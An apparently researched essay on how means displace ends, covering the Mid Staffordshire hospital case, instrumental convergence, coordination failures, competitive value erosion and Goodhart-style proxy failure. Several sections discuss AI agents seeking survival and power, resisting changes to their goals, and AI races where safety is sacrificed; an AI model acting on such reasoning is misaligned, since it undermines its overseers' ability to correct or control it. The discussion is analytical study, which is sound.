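# How Instrumental Goals Displace Final Goals Without a Coordination Failure

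## Means, ends, selection and coordination failure

People and organizations adopt means to reach ends. A family saves money to live well later, and a charity raises funds to feed people. Sometimes the means displaces the end. The family keeps saving after the money has stopped buying anything it wants, or the charity starts choosing its programmes to please donors. Sociologists, economists, psychologists and AI researchers have described versions of this, with different names and explanations.

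According to *NHS standards* (Bidgood, 2013), the board of the trust that ran a hospital in Stafford, in the English Midlands, decided in 2005 to seek foundation status. This status gives a hospital in the National Health Service more independence from central government. To qualify, a trust had to show strong finances and meet targets on measures such as waiting times. Both were sensible means to good care, since a solvent hospital that sees people quickly can usually look after them better. But between 2005 and 2009, many of the hospital's patients suffered appallingly. One report by Robert Francis, the barrister who led the official inquiries, opens its account of the patients' experience with chapters on continence care, safety and personal hygiene.

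Francis put most of the blame on the board, which had failed to listen to patients or correct poor care. HFMA's *The Francis report*, a summary for health-service finance managers, records that he traced this failure in part to a focus on access targets and finances. In HFMA's *Plain speaking*, he also names the application for foundation status as a cause, and calls it remarkable how little attention anyone had paid to how the proposed savings would affect care. The official report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry lists warning signs from 2001 onwards, four years before the board's decision, so the application can't be the only cause. It is also unclear whether board members came to value the status itself or just assumed that good care would come with it.

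Competition, a popular explanation for cases like this, doesn't fit Stafford very well. In a competition, each party would rather keep to its purpose, but any that does loses ground to those that don't, and a binding agreement among them would in principle solve the problem. But trusts qualified by meeting a standard, and one trust's success did not reduce another's chance. How, then, can a means displace an end without pressure from rivals, and would better coordination help?

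### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal (or terminal goal, or end) is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or means, is something the agent values because it helps to bring about something else. As the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes, people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate once they know the chocolate is gone. The trip depended on the belief that it would get them chocolate, but their liking for chocolate doesn't depend on such a belief. Many goals are both final and instrumental. Most people want to be healthy for its own sake and also because illness gets in the way of their other goals.

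Terminalization occurs when an agent comes to value an instrumental goal for its own sake. The agent then keeps the goal even if it stops believing that pursuing it serves a further end.

The means that displace ends are usually money, influence or survival. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers a reason why agents pursue these so widely, called instrumental convergence. Some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent with almost any plan for the future has a reason to survive so that it can carry out the plan.

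Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise. Picture an agent choosing between options *a* and *b*, each of which leads on to further choices and chance events and finally to some outcome. After each option, a certain set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) remains open to the agent. Call these sets L(*a*) and L(*b*). Now suppose we know nothing about the agent's final goals, and model that ignorance by drawing its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Tarsney proves two results for an agent that maximizes expected utility:

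- If L(*a*) contains everything in L(*b*) and more besides, the agent is more likely to choose *a* than *b*.
- If L(*b*) lies wholly in the interior of L(*a*), so that *a* widens the options in every direction, the agent chooses *a* with probability 1.

The second holds because, whatever the best lottery in L(*b*) is, L(*a*) contains a slightly better one, which shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Survival fits this scheme because a dead agent has exactly one lottery left, and a living agent can more or less get that one by doing nothing. The size of the set represents influence, in the sense of being able to affect what happens. Money also fits if it helps whatever the agent's end is, though Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization. The larger limitation is that real options rarely fit this scheme, because nearly every choice rules something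 out.

An agent doesn't always pursue means that would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent's other ends normally limit its pursuit of means, so an explanation of displacement has to show how they stopped doing so.

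Convergence alone does not displace final goals. Someone who saves for forty years and then spends the money on what they always wanted has used a means correctly. But convergence does explain why displacement is hard to spot, since the saver and the miser behave alike until it is time to spend.

Bostrom argues that agents have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change, because a future self that still has those goals will work towards them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, partly agrees, finding a bias towards preserving desires even when an agent's desires are picked at random. If they are right, a rational agent should resist displacement, which makes displacement puzzling. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues instead that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Bostrom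 himself allows for exceptions. For example, an agent that nobody trusts might sensibly choose to terminalize promise-keeping, making it a final goal and letting others verify this so that they will deal with the agent.

### Selection, choice and drift

Displacement can also happen without anyone's values changing. Suppose a hospital promotes the managers whose wards hit the waiting-time target. After ten years, most of its senior staff may be people who care a great deal about waiting times, even though nobody intended that result.

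This is selection, a process in which some variants become more common because of their effects, whether or not anyone intends it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for the biological version in 1970. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' success in doing so. In Darwin's example, long-legged wolves catch more prey and leave more offspring, who also have long legs. Among the hospital's managers, promotion and imitation take the place of inheritance. How far the theory applies beyond living things is disputed, and anyone who applies it to an organization needs to explain what varies and how it is copied.

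Deliberate choice differs from undirected selection, even where it has the same effect on the numbers. A pigeon breeder picks parents with a result in mind, so you can argue with the breeder about that aim. Wolves' legs became longer without anyone aiming for it, so there is no one to argue with. The hospital's case involves both, because its board chose the promotion rule but not the kind of senior staff that the rule produced.

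Random drift differs from selection, though either can produce the same outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recommends the illustration of a blindfolded person drawing balls from an urn of mixed colours. A small handful may well have different proportions from the urn, though colour played no part in any draw. On the account that the philosopher Roberta Millstein defends, a process is selection if the differences between the variants cause the differences in their success, and drift if they don't. So a small firm full of people who love growth isn't, by itself, evidence of selection, since a few chance hires could produce the same result. One would have to show that people were hired or kept because they loved growth.

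### What it takes to have an end

An end has to exist before anything can displace it, and people easily see ends where there are none, as in Bostrom's example of the driver who says that the car didn't want to start. Bostrom suggests that for an agent to really have a set of motivations, the set may need to be functionally integrated with the way the agent makes decisions. By this standard, a system has an end to the extent that it drops a means that stops serving the end and looks for another.

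The distinction between means and ends is fairly easy to apply to a person. One can ask why they want money, although people misreport their motives, and one can watch what they do when they have to choose between money and what they wanted it for.

Organizations are a harder case. A hospital's stated purpose may not guide its decisions, and each of its staff has their own ends. Sociologists use "goal displacement" to mean that an organization's rules, measures or survival have replaced its stated purpose. Showing that this has happened requires evidence that the stated purpose once guided decisions, because otherwise there was no goal to displace.

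An evolved animal's goals are easily confused with the reasons those goals evolved. An animal with a taste for sugar pursues sugar. The taste spread because ancestors who had it got more energy and left more offspring, but offspring were never the aim of the taste, and evolution has no aims. Saying that sugar has displaced reproduction as the animal's end is therefore a metaphor, which can be helpful as long as readers don't conclude that the animal has abandoned something it used to value.

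### Coordination failure and how to test for it

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party ranks below another they could reach together if binding agreement were free. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a version with hats in place of prisoners. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must either give their cap to the other or keep it, and two caps are better than one. Say that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. The payoffs, with Bill's first, are:

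| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and 2 by giving it. If Rose keeps hers, he gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Bill therefore does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does, and the same is true for her. Both keep their caps and get 1, although both would have preferred the swap. Any game has this structure if the temptation to defect alone (3) is greater than the reward for cooperating together (2), which is greater than the punishment for defecting together (1), which is greater than the payoff for cooperating alone (0). If a court would enforce a contract to swap, Bill and Rose would exchange caps.

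This suggests a test for any case in which a means has displaced an end. Would the displacement stop if all the parties could negotiate a binding agreement, police it and punish violations without effort or expense? The test holds fixed what the parties want and know. If those could change too, nearly every failure would count as a coordination failure and the test would be useless.

The test sorts causes, but it doesn't predict that anyone will get such an agreement, and often they can't. Acemoglu argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that people who hold political power cannot bind their own future actions, because no outside agency can force them to keep a deal.

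Most of the trouble at Stafford fails the test, because it would have remained even if the board, the staff, the regulator and the ministry could have signed any agreement they liked at no cost. A board that believed care was adequate would have seen no need for an agreement. Francis found, according to HFMA, that the Department of Health and the regional health authority were too remote, and a contract would not have changed that. An agreement would also have needed terms that somebody could check, such as waiting times, which invites proxy failure (the divergence of a measure from its goal once people are rewarded for the measure). Some of the trouble might still pass the test. If nurses each saw bad care but kept quiet because speaking up alone was risky, a pact to speak together would have helped.

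A street of shops can illustrate three situations that need to be distinguished. In the first, two shopkeepers each stay open until midnight because the other does. Both took up the trade to have a decent life, and both would rather be at home. A free, binding agreement to close at eight would give them both what they want, so this race is a coordination failure.

Suppose one shopkeeper loves expansion for its own sake and reinvests every pound of profit, while the neighbour takes Sundays off. Twenty years later the expander owns the street. This is value erosion, the loss of valued things because agents that sacrifice them outcompete agents that do not. But the expander likes the result and has no reason to agree to limits. Perhaps the neighbour could have paid the expander to hold back, and if some payment would have left both better off, this was a coordination failure. If not, an agreement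 can't help, and somebody would have to constrain the expander. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" is the best-known popular account of how competition erodes values.

In the final case, the street has only one shop. Its owner went into business to support a family, but has come to enjoy watching the total in the accounts rise and now misses the children's birthdays to work on them. The owner has no rival to make a treaty with. We could treat the owner's earlier and later selves as two parties who negotiate, but the later self loves the total and so is in the same position as the expander.

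### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the distinction between final and instrumental goals is itself confused, and he draws an analogy with genes. The genes for chlorophyll matter so much to plants that evolution hardly ever modifies them. Calling them "terminal" genes would lead to the correct prediction that the plant's other genes will evolve in ways that help pass them on, even though no genes are terminal. Some genes evolved first, and so many later ones now depend on them that replacing them would break too much.

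Ngo thinks human values grow in the same way. People start with some early values and develop strategies for serving them. These strategies harden into goals and give rise to further strategies, forming a web in which no goal is essentially final. One can describe all of this in terms of which goals have power over others and which are easiest to replace. He does not regret the process, since the new goals may satisfy the old ones while going far beyond them.

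Ngo's view seems too strong as a complete account of human motivation. Many people do a job for decades without growing to love it and quit as soon as they can afford to, so some means never become ends. The view's optimism is also open to question. Consider the founders of a small research charity that is about to become a giant corporation, whose lawyers, executives and publicists will bring new goals. If the founders would press a button that kept all that growth in the service of the original purpose, with no downside, they are drawing the distinction between means and ends that Ngo wants to drop, and they have a reason to draw it.

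Even if Ngo is right, one goal can still control another, and it can lose that control. A goal controls a means if evidence that the means no longer serves the goal is enough to change the means. Displacement is then the loss of that control, and one can look for it without deciding whether any goal is final "all the way down". One can also ask whether the change was a loss by the standards of the people who began with the older goal, and sometimes it was not. For the savings at Stafford, the question is whether evidence of harm to patients would have changed the plans. Francis's complaint was that hardly anyone had looked for such evidence.

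## How competition between agents erodes values

Competition explains little of what went wrong at Stafford, but it could explain how whole populations lose their final goals. In the example of the street of shops, the owner who took Sundays off lost out to the one who never did. Several writers have asked whether competition could erode everything people value in the same way, on a much larger scale.

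### How the losses happen

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out an extreme case in which civilizations spread through space. Small craft called "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, where colonies grow and launch more seeds. The colonists want different things, nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, and the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it. Hanson asks what sort of colonists will occupy the leading edge of the expansion after a very long time.

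Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and on average one in *A* survives the journey. Each colony then founds an average of *G* = *N*/*A* new colonies. If *G* is above 1 at the leading edge, some colonists there could launch earlier, before their colony can build as many seeds, or aim for more distant stars, which fewer seeds reach, and still replace themselves. They would pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new leading edge. This continues until the edge moves at the highest speed for which *G* is at least 1, and at that speed *G* equals 1. A colony that can build a million seeds therefore sends them on journeys so hard that, on average, only one survives.

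Colonists who use a star for anything other than further colonization fall behind. Those left behind will also chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations if they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He was trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens, and he proposes no remedy. In a message to Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) called catching violators the trickiest part of enforcing property rights in space, because the resources needed to catch a colonist who has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with the colonist's lead. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

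In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes losses that could happen without anyone leaving Earth. He imagines that people can "upload", or run a detailed copy of their brain on a computer, and that uploads can copy themselves and trade mental skills. An upload could then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts or a language module to write a letter. Some uploads will prefer to do these things themselves, but they will be less efficient and will lose out over time. Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only modules trading with each other. Such a society could be enormously rich and inventive without containing anyone who is conscious.

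In his other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Minds that do nothing except repetitive work outcompete minds that stop for music or friendship. We enjoy such things because a taste for them once helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and nothing guarantees that it will keep helping. We also can't count on being rich enough to afford fun. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, whose growth is limited by the many years it takes to raise children. An upload could copy itself immediately. A population that doubled every few days would soon outgrow any economy, and incomes would fall until most uploads could barely cover their running costs.

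Bostrom doubts that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off, like the peacock's tail, because advanced minds could have an auditor inspect them instead. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches to judge a borrower's wealth.

He describes both scenarios to undermine the belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good, and his arguments are strong enough for that. He doesn't predict that either will happen. If the danger is real, he would tax outsourcing and subsidize the kinds of mind we value. He thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could sustain these policies, because a country that tried them alone would lose ground to less scrupulous ones.

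Bostrom gives three reasons why people who value art and friendship might not pay for them. More efficient competitors might rob them. Their own tastes might change, or their children might not share them. Even if a million people want there to be art-lovers in the distant future, each can do so little about it that they all spend their money on something else. A free and binding agreement among the million would solve only the last problem. It wouldn't stop art-lovers from losing their taste for art, and robbers would sign only if they gained more from peace than from robbery.

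The losses described so far come mostly from some agents replacing others, but Bostrom also points out that a power that expects to fall behind may cut back on what it values before anyone overtakes it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe emphasizes this possibility in *AI Governance* (2020). He starts with developers who cut corners on safety to stay ahead, then argues that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that trades off against competitive performance. He calls this value erosion, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, he says that once one group has an advantage, everyone else can either adopt what the fitter group does or lose their resources to it.

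Dafoe (2022) gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who prepared notes for a hearing in the US Congress in case anyone proposed breaking up the company. He planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. People who accept this argument, whether or not it is correct, would give up some market competition to avoid strengthening a rival, even though they still value competition.

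Two centuries of fierce competition have left most people richer and freer, which seems to count against the claim that competition erodes values. Dafoe answers that competition rewarded treating people well because industrial machines made human labour more productive and states came to need educated and supportive citizens. If AI replaces human labour, that reward could vanish. He also notes that life did not obviously improve after the invention of farming. His answer weakens the objection a good deal, though it isn't evidence that values are eroding now. As remedies, he suggests norms, treaties and institutions that can check compliance. Slow erosion might be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, or it might be so slow that people keep putting off a response.

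### Fish farmers and rats

Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) collects more than a dozen such stories. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farmer runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. They notice and switch off their own filters, and everyone earns nothing again.

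In another story, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A sect of rats then gives up art to concentrate on surviving and breeding, and after some generations only its descendants are left on the island.

Alexander sees one process in all of this. In a competition for some good, whoever sacrifices another value to get more of it prospers, and the rest must do the same or disappear. He names the process Moloch, after the god in the Hebrew Bible to whom parents sacrificed their children. Spare resources slow it down, as do physical limits (even the harshest employer has to let workers sleep) and the need to please customers and voters. Coordination can stop it. He expects technology to weaken most of these restraints. In the long run, he puts his hope in a singleton, in this case an AI that shares human values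 and is powerful enough to end the competition.

The fish farmers would all sign a treaty because each of them prefers $700 to nothing, so their problem is a coordination failure. The rats that gave up art have no reason to sign one, since they don't miss art and already have the island.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in 2025 and complained that Alexander's essay does not draw it clearly enough. Carlsmith calls the fish farmers' kind of problem a negative-sum dynamic, and arms races are the classic case. In a standard model that Dafoe applies to races for AI, two rational players each waste, on average, a third of what the prize is worth to them. Agreements to prevent this are hard to reach and harder to enforce, but neither player wants the waste.

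The rats' case is worse, because good values lose there even if no one wastes anything.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2019 that we might start by assuming that good values are not at a disadvantage. His "strategy-stealing assumption" is named after a proof about games. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, such as noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy themselves.

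Christiano's version concerns influence over the long-run future. It assumes that any strategy one group uses to gain influence can be copied by another group with the same starting resources, with about the same success. Suppose some people who want happy lives compete with an AI that wants paperclips. Both should gather energy, build factories and defend their territory. Their behaviour need only differ at the end, when one side makes happy lives and the other makes paperclips. If the assumption holds, people who start with 99% of the world's resources should end up with about 99% of the influence. Competition could still waste a lot, but it would not favour bad values over good ones.

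Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail, and Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which values growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy let an agent reach the next one 1% faster. The paperclip-maker wouldn't burn it, because it wants to make the galaxy into paperclips, and it would join the people who want happy lives in a treaty against burning galaxies. The locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it burns it and gets ahead.

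Values can also make agents less competitive in more ordinary ways. People who refuse to lie or steal can't copy a strategy that depends on lying and stealing. If the most effective strategy involves a great deal of suffering, those who mind suffering are at a disadvantage to those who don't. Because humans are fragile, anyone who wants to protect them has a vulnerability to defend. An agent that doesn't stop to reflect will act sooner than one that does, even if reflection would have changed its mind.

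Carlsmith admits that locusts are a slightly unfair example, because he can pick whatever values would compete best against ours. Nobody has shown that such agents will exist, but he suspects that competition favours them, since an agent that values power or growth for its own sake may pursue it more single-mindedly. If so, competition between agents would favour terminalization within them.

### What each side would sign

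A small example helps to show what a treaty could and couldn't do here. Two groups start with equal wealth. The Growers reinvest everything and grow at 5% a year. The Spenders use a tenth of their growth for the things they care about, and so grow at 4.5%. If growth is continuous, then after *t* years the Growers are richer by a factor of

e^((0.05 − 0.045)*t*).

After 500 years this is e^2.5, or about 12 (about 11 if interest is added once a year). The Spenders' share of the total has fallen from half to about 8%, and after another 500 years it will be below 1%.

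The Spenders are also about six billion times richer than when they started, so it is not obvious that they have lost anything. Bostrom says one kind of agent can outcompete another in two senses, by driving it to extinction or merely by leaving it with an ever smaller share. He regards even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the winners take space and matter that could have served better purposes. Arithmetic supports him in one respect, since nothing physical can grow at 5% for very long, and once there is no more room, each group can grow only at the other's expense.

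Whether a treaty would help depends on why the Growers reinvest everything. If they like music and holidays as much as the Spenders do, and save only because they fear falling behind, both groups would sign a treaty to spend a tenth of their growth. Each group would keep half of the total and still have its holidays.

Now suppose the Growers value growth itself. A treaty that held them to 4.5% growth would leave them, after 500 years, with a twelfth of what they could have had. The Spenders can't compensate them for this loss, since fair compensation would be about eleven times everything the Spenders would own by then, so this displacement is not a coordination failure.

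Some agents who value growth can be coordinated with, so Carlsmith's conclusion that one can't coordinate with locusts goes too far if it is applied to everyone who values growth. Suppose that each group also spends 1% of its wealth every year on weapons, for fear of the other. The Growers now grow at 4% and the Spenders at 3.5%. The Growers should be keen to disarm, because weapons slow their growth. If both sides disarm, then after 500 years each will be e^5, or about 148, times richer than it would have been. But the Growers will still be 12 times richer than the Spenders, so the treaty ends the wasteful spending without reducing the erosion of values.

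Some treaties can protect the Spenders' ends directly. Suppose only 100 stars are left, and a war over them would destroy 20 and leave the winner with the other 80. If the sides are evenly matched, each can expect 40 stars from fighting. If they care only about the expected number of stars, both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40. The Growers would therefore accept a border that limits their growth, even though growth is all they want.

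The Spenders should agree on a border early, though. If the odds of winning a war depend on wealth, then after 500 years the Spenders could expect only about 6 stars from fighting, and the Growers would concede at most about 26. At the start, the Spenders might have got anything from 40 to 60. The Growers must also respect the border after they become stronger, and real agreements often fail at this point.

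Bostrom sees no reason to expect that all the agents with worthwhile lives would be on the same side in a general struggle for resources. He imagines alliances between agents with and without such lives, and coalitions bargaining for support. If advanced minds could make permanent commitments, some of those who value art and friendship might join the winning coalition and have their safety guaranteed for good.

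Carlsmith's conclusion does hold for locusts in his strict sense. An agent that loves burning galaxies gains nothing by agreeing to burn fewer, and one that loves weapons won't want to disarm. Growers who care only about how their share compares with the Spenders' won't want to either, because disarmament doesn't change the shares. But it's unclear how many growth-loving agents would be like this, since even a company obsessed with growth is usually happy to settle a lawsuit.

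### Can the ends wait?

In the example, the Spenders fall behind because they spend as they go. If they reinvested everything for 500 years and only then started to enjoy themselves, they would keep pace with the Growers during that time. Some writers argue on these grounds that how well an agent competes may not depend on its values, so that agents with almost any values can compete in the long run.

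Competition erodes a group's values only if keeping them slows its growth substantially or the competition lasts a very long time. A group that gives up a fraction *f* of its growth rate *g* for *t* years falls behind by a factor of e^(*fgt*). If *f* is 0.1, *g* is 5% and *t* is 500, the group falls behind by a factor of about 12. If *f* is only 0.001, the gap after 500 years is about 2.5%.

In a race to settle space, keeping one's values might be only a slight handicap, and the race might not last forever. A self-copying probe would have to carry a vast store of technical knowledge anyway, and an instruction to build happy lives once the race is over would add very little to it. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time a rival had travelled ten billion light-years. The race would also end, because the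 expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Those who reach the last accessible galaxies would have no reason to burn them for extra speed.

Much then depends on whether whoever reaches a star first can hold it using few resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's argument put the chance of this at about 80%, and guessed that ignoring locusts would lose only around a fifth of the future's value. These estimates are hard to assess because there is no evidence from actual wars between stars.

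Some final goals can't be postponed. A father who wants to watch his children grow up can't do it after 500 years of reinvestment, and being honest or kind later doesn't undo any cheating or cruelty that winning required.

An agent's final goal also has to survive until the agent can pursue it. Over a long race, an agent will change itself many times and create many successors. If it wants them to share its values, it has to check that they do, and it may have to reject powerful designs that it can't check. An agent that is content with any powerful successor doesn't have to check their values or reject designs for this reason. Some very influential countries began as colonies that later broke away, and the countries that recklessly founded them shaped more of the world than they would have by founding none. Competition may therefore favour agents that care little about what their successors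 value.

Digital minds would have an advantage here because error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfect. Bostrom agrees that this would prevent random mutations, but not changes that come from learning, growing up or combining skills in new ways. He thinks a society that banned all of these would stagnate. The case for waiting therefore depends on an agent's ability to pursue instrumental goals for centuries without losing its final goals, and rivals are not the only threat to that ability.

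### Does competition make values of its own?

In December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a more optimistic view of competition. Plankton compete intensely in a seemingly uniform environment, yet no single type has taken over. When one type becomes common, others gain by specializing against it, so competition preserves variety. More importantly, Millidge argues, competition created human values in the first place. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution gave us affection, loyalty and the anger that makes us punish cheaters. Other social animals have similar drives. Human cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and honour. On this view, a world of many competing AIs might develop many of the same values.

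Millidge's argument assumes that the agents have roughly equal power, since otherwise the strongest could ignore the rest. It also assumes that they can gain from trade, can remember who cheated them, and lack the computing power to work out each time whether cheating would benefit them. People follow rules like "don't steal" partly because nobody can do that calculation. He admits that AIs might not meet these conditions. Some might be far more powerful than others, or able to merge with each other, and some might be able to do the calculation.

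Critics have replied that the competition Millidge describes would produce cooperative behaviour without the affection we care about. Most of us drop a habit as soon as it stops being useful. Someone who cooperates only for the benefits will drop allies in the same way, and we wouldn't call that friendship. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Even real affection among AIs might not extend to humans, just as our affection for each other has done little to improve how we treat chickens.

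The critics have the stronger argument about the future. Millidge shows that competition once produced values worth having, but it did so in creatures that could not easily calculate when to betray each other, which is one of the limits that advanced AI might remove. His history still matters for the larger question because it suggests that friendship began as something useful and came to matter for its own sake.

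*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The post accepts that an extremely intelligent paperclip-maker is possible, but denies that one would be likely to emerge from real competition and keep its goal. Such an agent would have to keep the everyday idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changed completely, and it would have to refuse changes to itself that would make it more capable but less devoted to paperclips. This would put it at a disadvantage against a rival that valued intelligence for its own sake. Because intelligence helps in nearly every way of life, unlike a specialised trait such as a claw, the post expects competition to turn intelligence into the final goal of whatever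 wins.

One objection is that the paperclip-maker can also pursue intelligence, as a means of making paperclips. According to the post, it can, but its motives probably wouldn't survive as it kept rethinking and redesigning itself. Another objection is that ants do very well without being clever, and simple agents that copy themselves quickly might overwhelm more intelligent ones by sheer numbers.

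The larger weakness is that *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* does not estimate how much keeping a fixed goal slows an agent's growth. If it slows growth by a tenth, the paperclip-maker will soon be left behind, but if it slows growth by only a trillionth, the universe may run out before the difference shows. The post does list findings that would count against its argument, such as AI models that keep their literal training goals even as their picture of the world changes.

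Winners that valued intelligence for its own sake would closely resemble Carlsmith's locusts and might be just as indifferent to humans. Carlsmith thinks even a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, because its inhabitants would have to be clever enough to build spaceships. That world would contain a great many conscious beings if any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious; otherwise, it might be the society without conscious beings that Bostrom feared.

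## How pursuing a measure pulls it away from the goal

People who face no competition can still lose track of a goal by pursuing it through something they can count. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared that the city's rats would spread bubonic plague, so they paid rat catchers for every corpse. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials switched to paying anyone one cent per tail, and residents brought in thousands. Then people began to see live rats without tails, perhaps because catchers had let them go to breed, and some residents started farming rats. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the number in the city surged.

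*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to introduce proxy failure. A proxy is an observable quantity that stands for a goal nobody can observe or reward directly. It fails when rewarding it, or selecting for it, makes it diverge from the goal. This was not terminalization, because the officials wanted fewer rats throughout, even though their money bought something else.

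### Earlier versions of the idea

Several people described the pattern in the 1970s. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing it first and says the economist Charles Goodhart noticed it independently. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, made the narrower point that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

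If a school's test scores stop tracking what its pupils know, Goodhart's law has held, but the school may still teach well. Campbell's law adds that the teaching itself may suffer.

In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected many such cases in his article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". In a similar case, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric paid its typists for each key they pressed, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over.

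The historian Jerry Muller, in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), tries to explain why organizations keep pursuing measures despite repeated warnings. He blames "metric fixation", the belief that standardized numbers can replace the judgment of experienced people, and that institutions work best when they publish those numbers and attach rewards and penalties to them. People hold on to this belief even when the results are bad. Some of the harms Muller describes involve no cheating. Staff spend time documenting their work instead of doing it, and doctors or teachers who feel distrusted may lose the will to do the parts of the job that nobody measures.

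### Why proxies are hard to avoid

John and colleagues describe all these cases as a regulator pursuing a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the goal was fewer rats, the agents were the residents and the proxy was the number of tails. An agent need not have aims. It can be a job applicant, a line of computer code or a peacock, as long as the regulator's feedback can change which agents exist or what they do.

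John and colleagues give three reasons why the regulator usually can't reward the goal directly. One is that many goals are hard to observe. Hanoi could not continuously count its rats, and even a perfect count would not have shown which residents deserved the money. Another is that nobody can foresee everything people might do to raise a proxy. To design a perfect proxy, the officials would have had to think of rat farms in advance.

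The third reason is that a regulator has to choose. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it should rank A above C, and a consistent ranking amounts to placing every option on a single scale. A university may look at twenty indicators before it promotes someone, but it still has to rank the candidates. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because a regulator doesn't have to be consistent. In two of the commentaries published with the article, Sacco suggests using several proxies that may conflict, as do Kurth-Nelson and colleagues. Braganza, John and colleagues accept in their reply, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), that this can reduce the risk.

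### Where the pressure comes from

According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal equally well. Higher stakes increase the pressure.

Suppose a teacher's pay depends on test scores. Explaining fractions well raises the scores and teaches the pupils something. A trip to a museum also teaches them something but doesn't raise their scores. Drilling them in the format of the test raises their scores but teaches them little. Whoever designed the bonus hoped for better lessons on fractions, but drilling may be the easiest way to gain a point, and it will take some of the time that would have gone to the museum trip.

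John and colleagues expect more complex systems to have more of these shortcuts. This is plausible, but they admit that nobody has tested it rigorously, and they don't formally model the whole mechanism.

This can happen without anyone cheating or even knowing that the proxy exists. The Virginia opossum can give birth to more young than it has teats, and one observer counted 18 newborns racing for 13 teats. Speed in the race is a rough sign of health, so the mother ends up raising mostly healthy young. But a less healthy newborn can win if more of its growth has gone into its forearms. Marsupials are now born with exceptionally strong forearms because the newborns that had them survived and passed them on.

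The newborns also compete with each other, which is a separate problem. Braganza and colleagues remark that if marsupials could sign contracts, they would all gain by halving the size of their front paws, since the same newborns would still win. Princeton University faced a similar problem when it tried to stop grade inflation on its own. Other universities didn't follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the attempt. Both cases are coordination failures. Such failures are common when a proxy compares agents with each other, but a proxy can fail without them.

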